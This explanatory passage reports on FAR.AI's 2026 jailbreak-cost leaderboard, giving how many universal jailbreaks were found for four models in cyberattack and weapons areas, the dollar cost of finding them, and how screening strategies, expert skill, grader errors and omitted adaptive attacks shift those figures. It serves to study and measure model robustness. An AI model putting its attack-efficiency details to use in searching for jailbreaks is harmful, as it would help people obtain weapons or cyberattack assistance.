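Another measure of security is how much an attacker would have to spend. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research non-profit, used this measure to test the safeguards of four models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes a search for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in an area. The five areas were cyberattacks and four kinds of weapons: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive.

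The researchers collected 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, which can combine in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red teamer:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
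| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

For the last two models, FAR.AI estimated that an attacker using its tools would have to spend more than $14,200 in each area. This figure comes from the rule of three, which replaces the zero successes with three, so it is roughly the cost of working through a third of the combinations. The bound therefore depends on how long FAR.AI searched, and would be ten times as high if ten times as many combinations had failed. Grok and Gemini have the same $14,200 bound for biological weapons, where the search also found nothing, so the figure can't be used to tell which of the four models is hardest to break in that area.

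A high cost is still useful evidence. It shows that someone with this toolkit and a few hundred dollars would probably succeed against Grok 4.5 but fail against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A success rate alone would not show this, because it leaves out the price of each attempt.

The cost also depends on how efficiently the attacker tests. FAR.AI's main estimate is for an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if it fails more than half, and tests the survivors on about 100. Finding a chemical-weapons jailbreak for Gemini this way costs $307. An attacker who ran the full test on every combination would spend about $3,300.

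Skill makes a similar difference. The expert's combinations worked against Grok 77% of the time, compared with 6.3% for random ones, and against Gemini 46% of the time, compared with 1.8%. If every combination cost the same to test, finding a jailbreak with the expert's combinations would cost about a twelfth as much as with random ones for Grok and a twenty-sixth as much for Gemini, not counting the expert's pay.

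A finding of no jailbreaks also depends on the grading. FAR.AI's automatic graders missed 23.6% of the successful answers that human reviewers identified. If they miss that share on every kind of request, a jailbreak that works 90% of the time would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. A random check of 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 is somewhat reassuring, because reviewers found no successful jailbreaks. By the rule of three, however, up to 1.5% of such answers could still have been successes.

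The most important omission is adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues left out because running them on every request would have cost too much. They note that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, so the $14,200 figure excludes the attacks most likely to break the two strongest ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, therefore describes the test as a floor and says it does not certify any model as secure.

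Finding a jailbreak can also cost more than using one. The first attacker may spend $20,000 and then post the jailbreak online for anyone to copy. A company that runs its own model can block the attack once it notices. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro points out that developers cannot do this for copies of an open-weight model that people download and run themselves.

We can't tell from FAR.AI's figures when the price will fall, but past tests suggest that a strong result may not last. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that every frontier model his team had tested eventually broke, although newer safeguards took much more work to defeat. He also found that attacks became more sophisticated as defences improved. An expert cut the cost of attacking the two weaker models more than tenfold using techniques already in the toolkit, so the price could fall sharply without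 a new discovery. A small criminal group could already afford $14,200.
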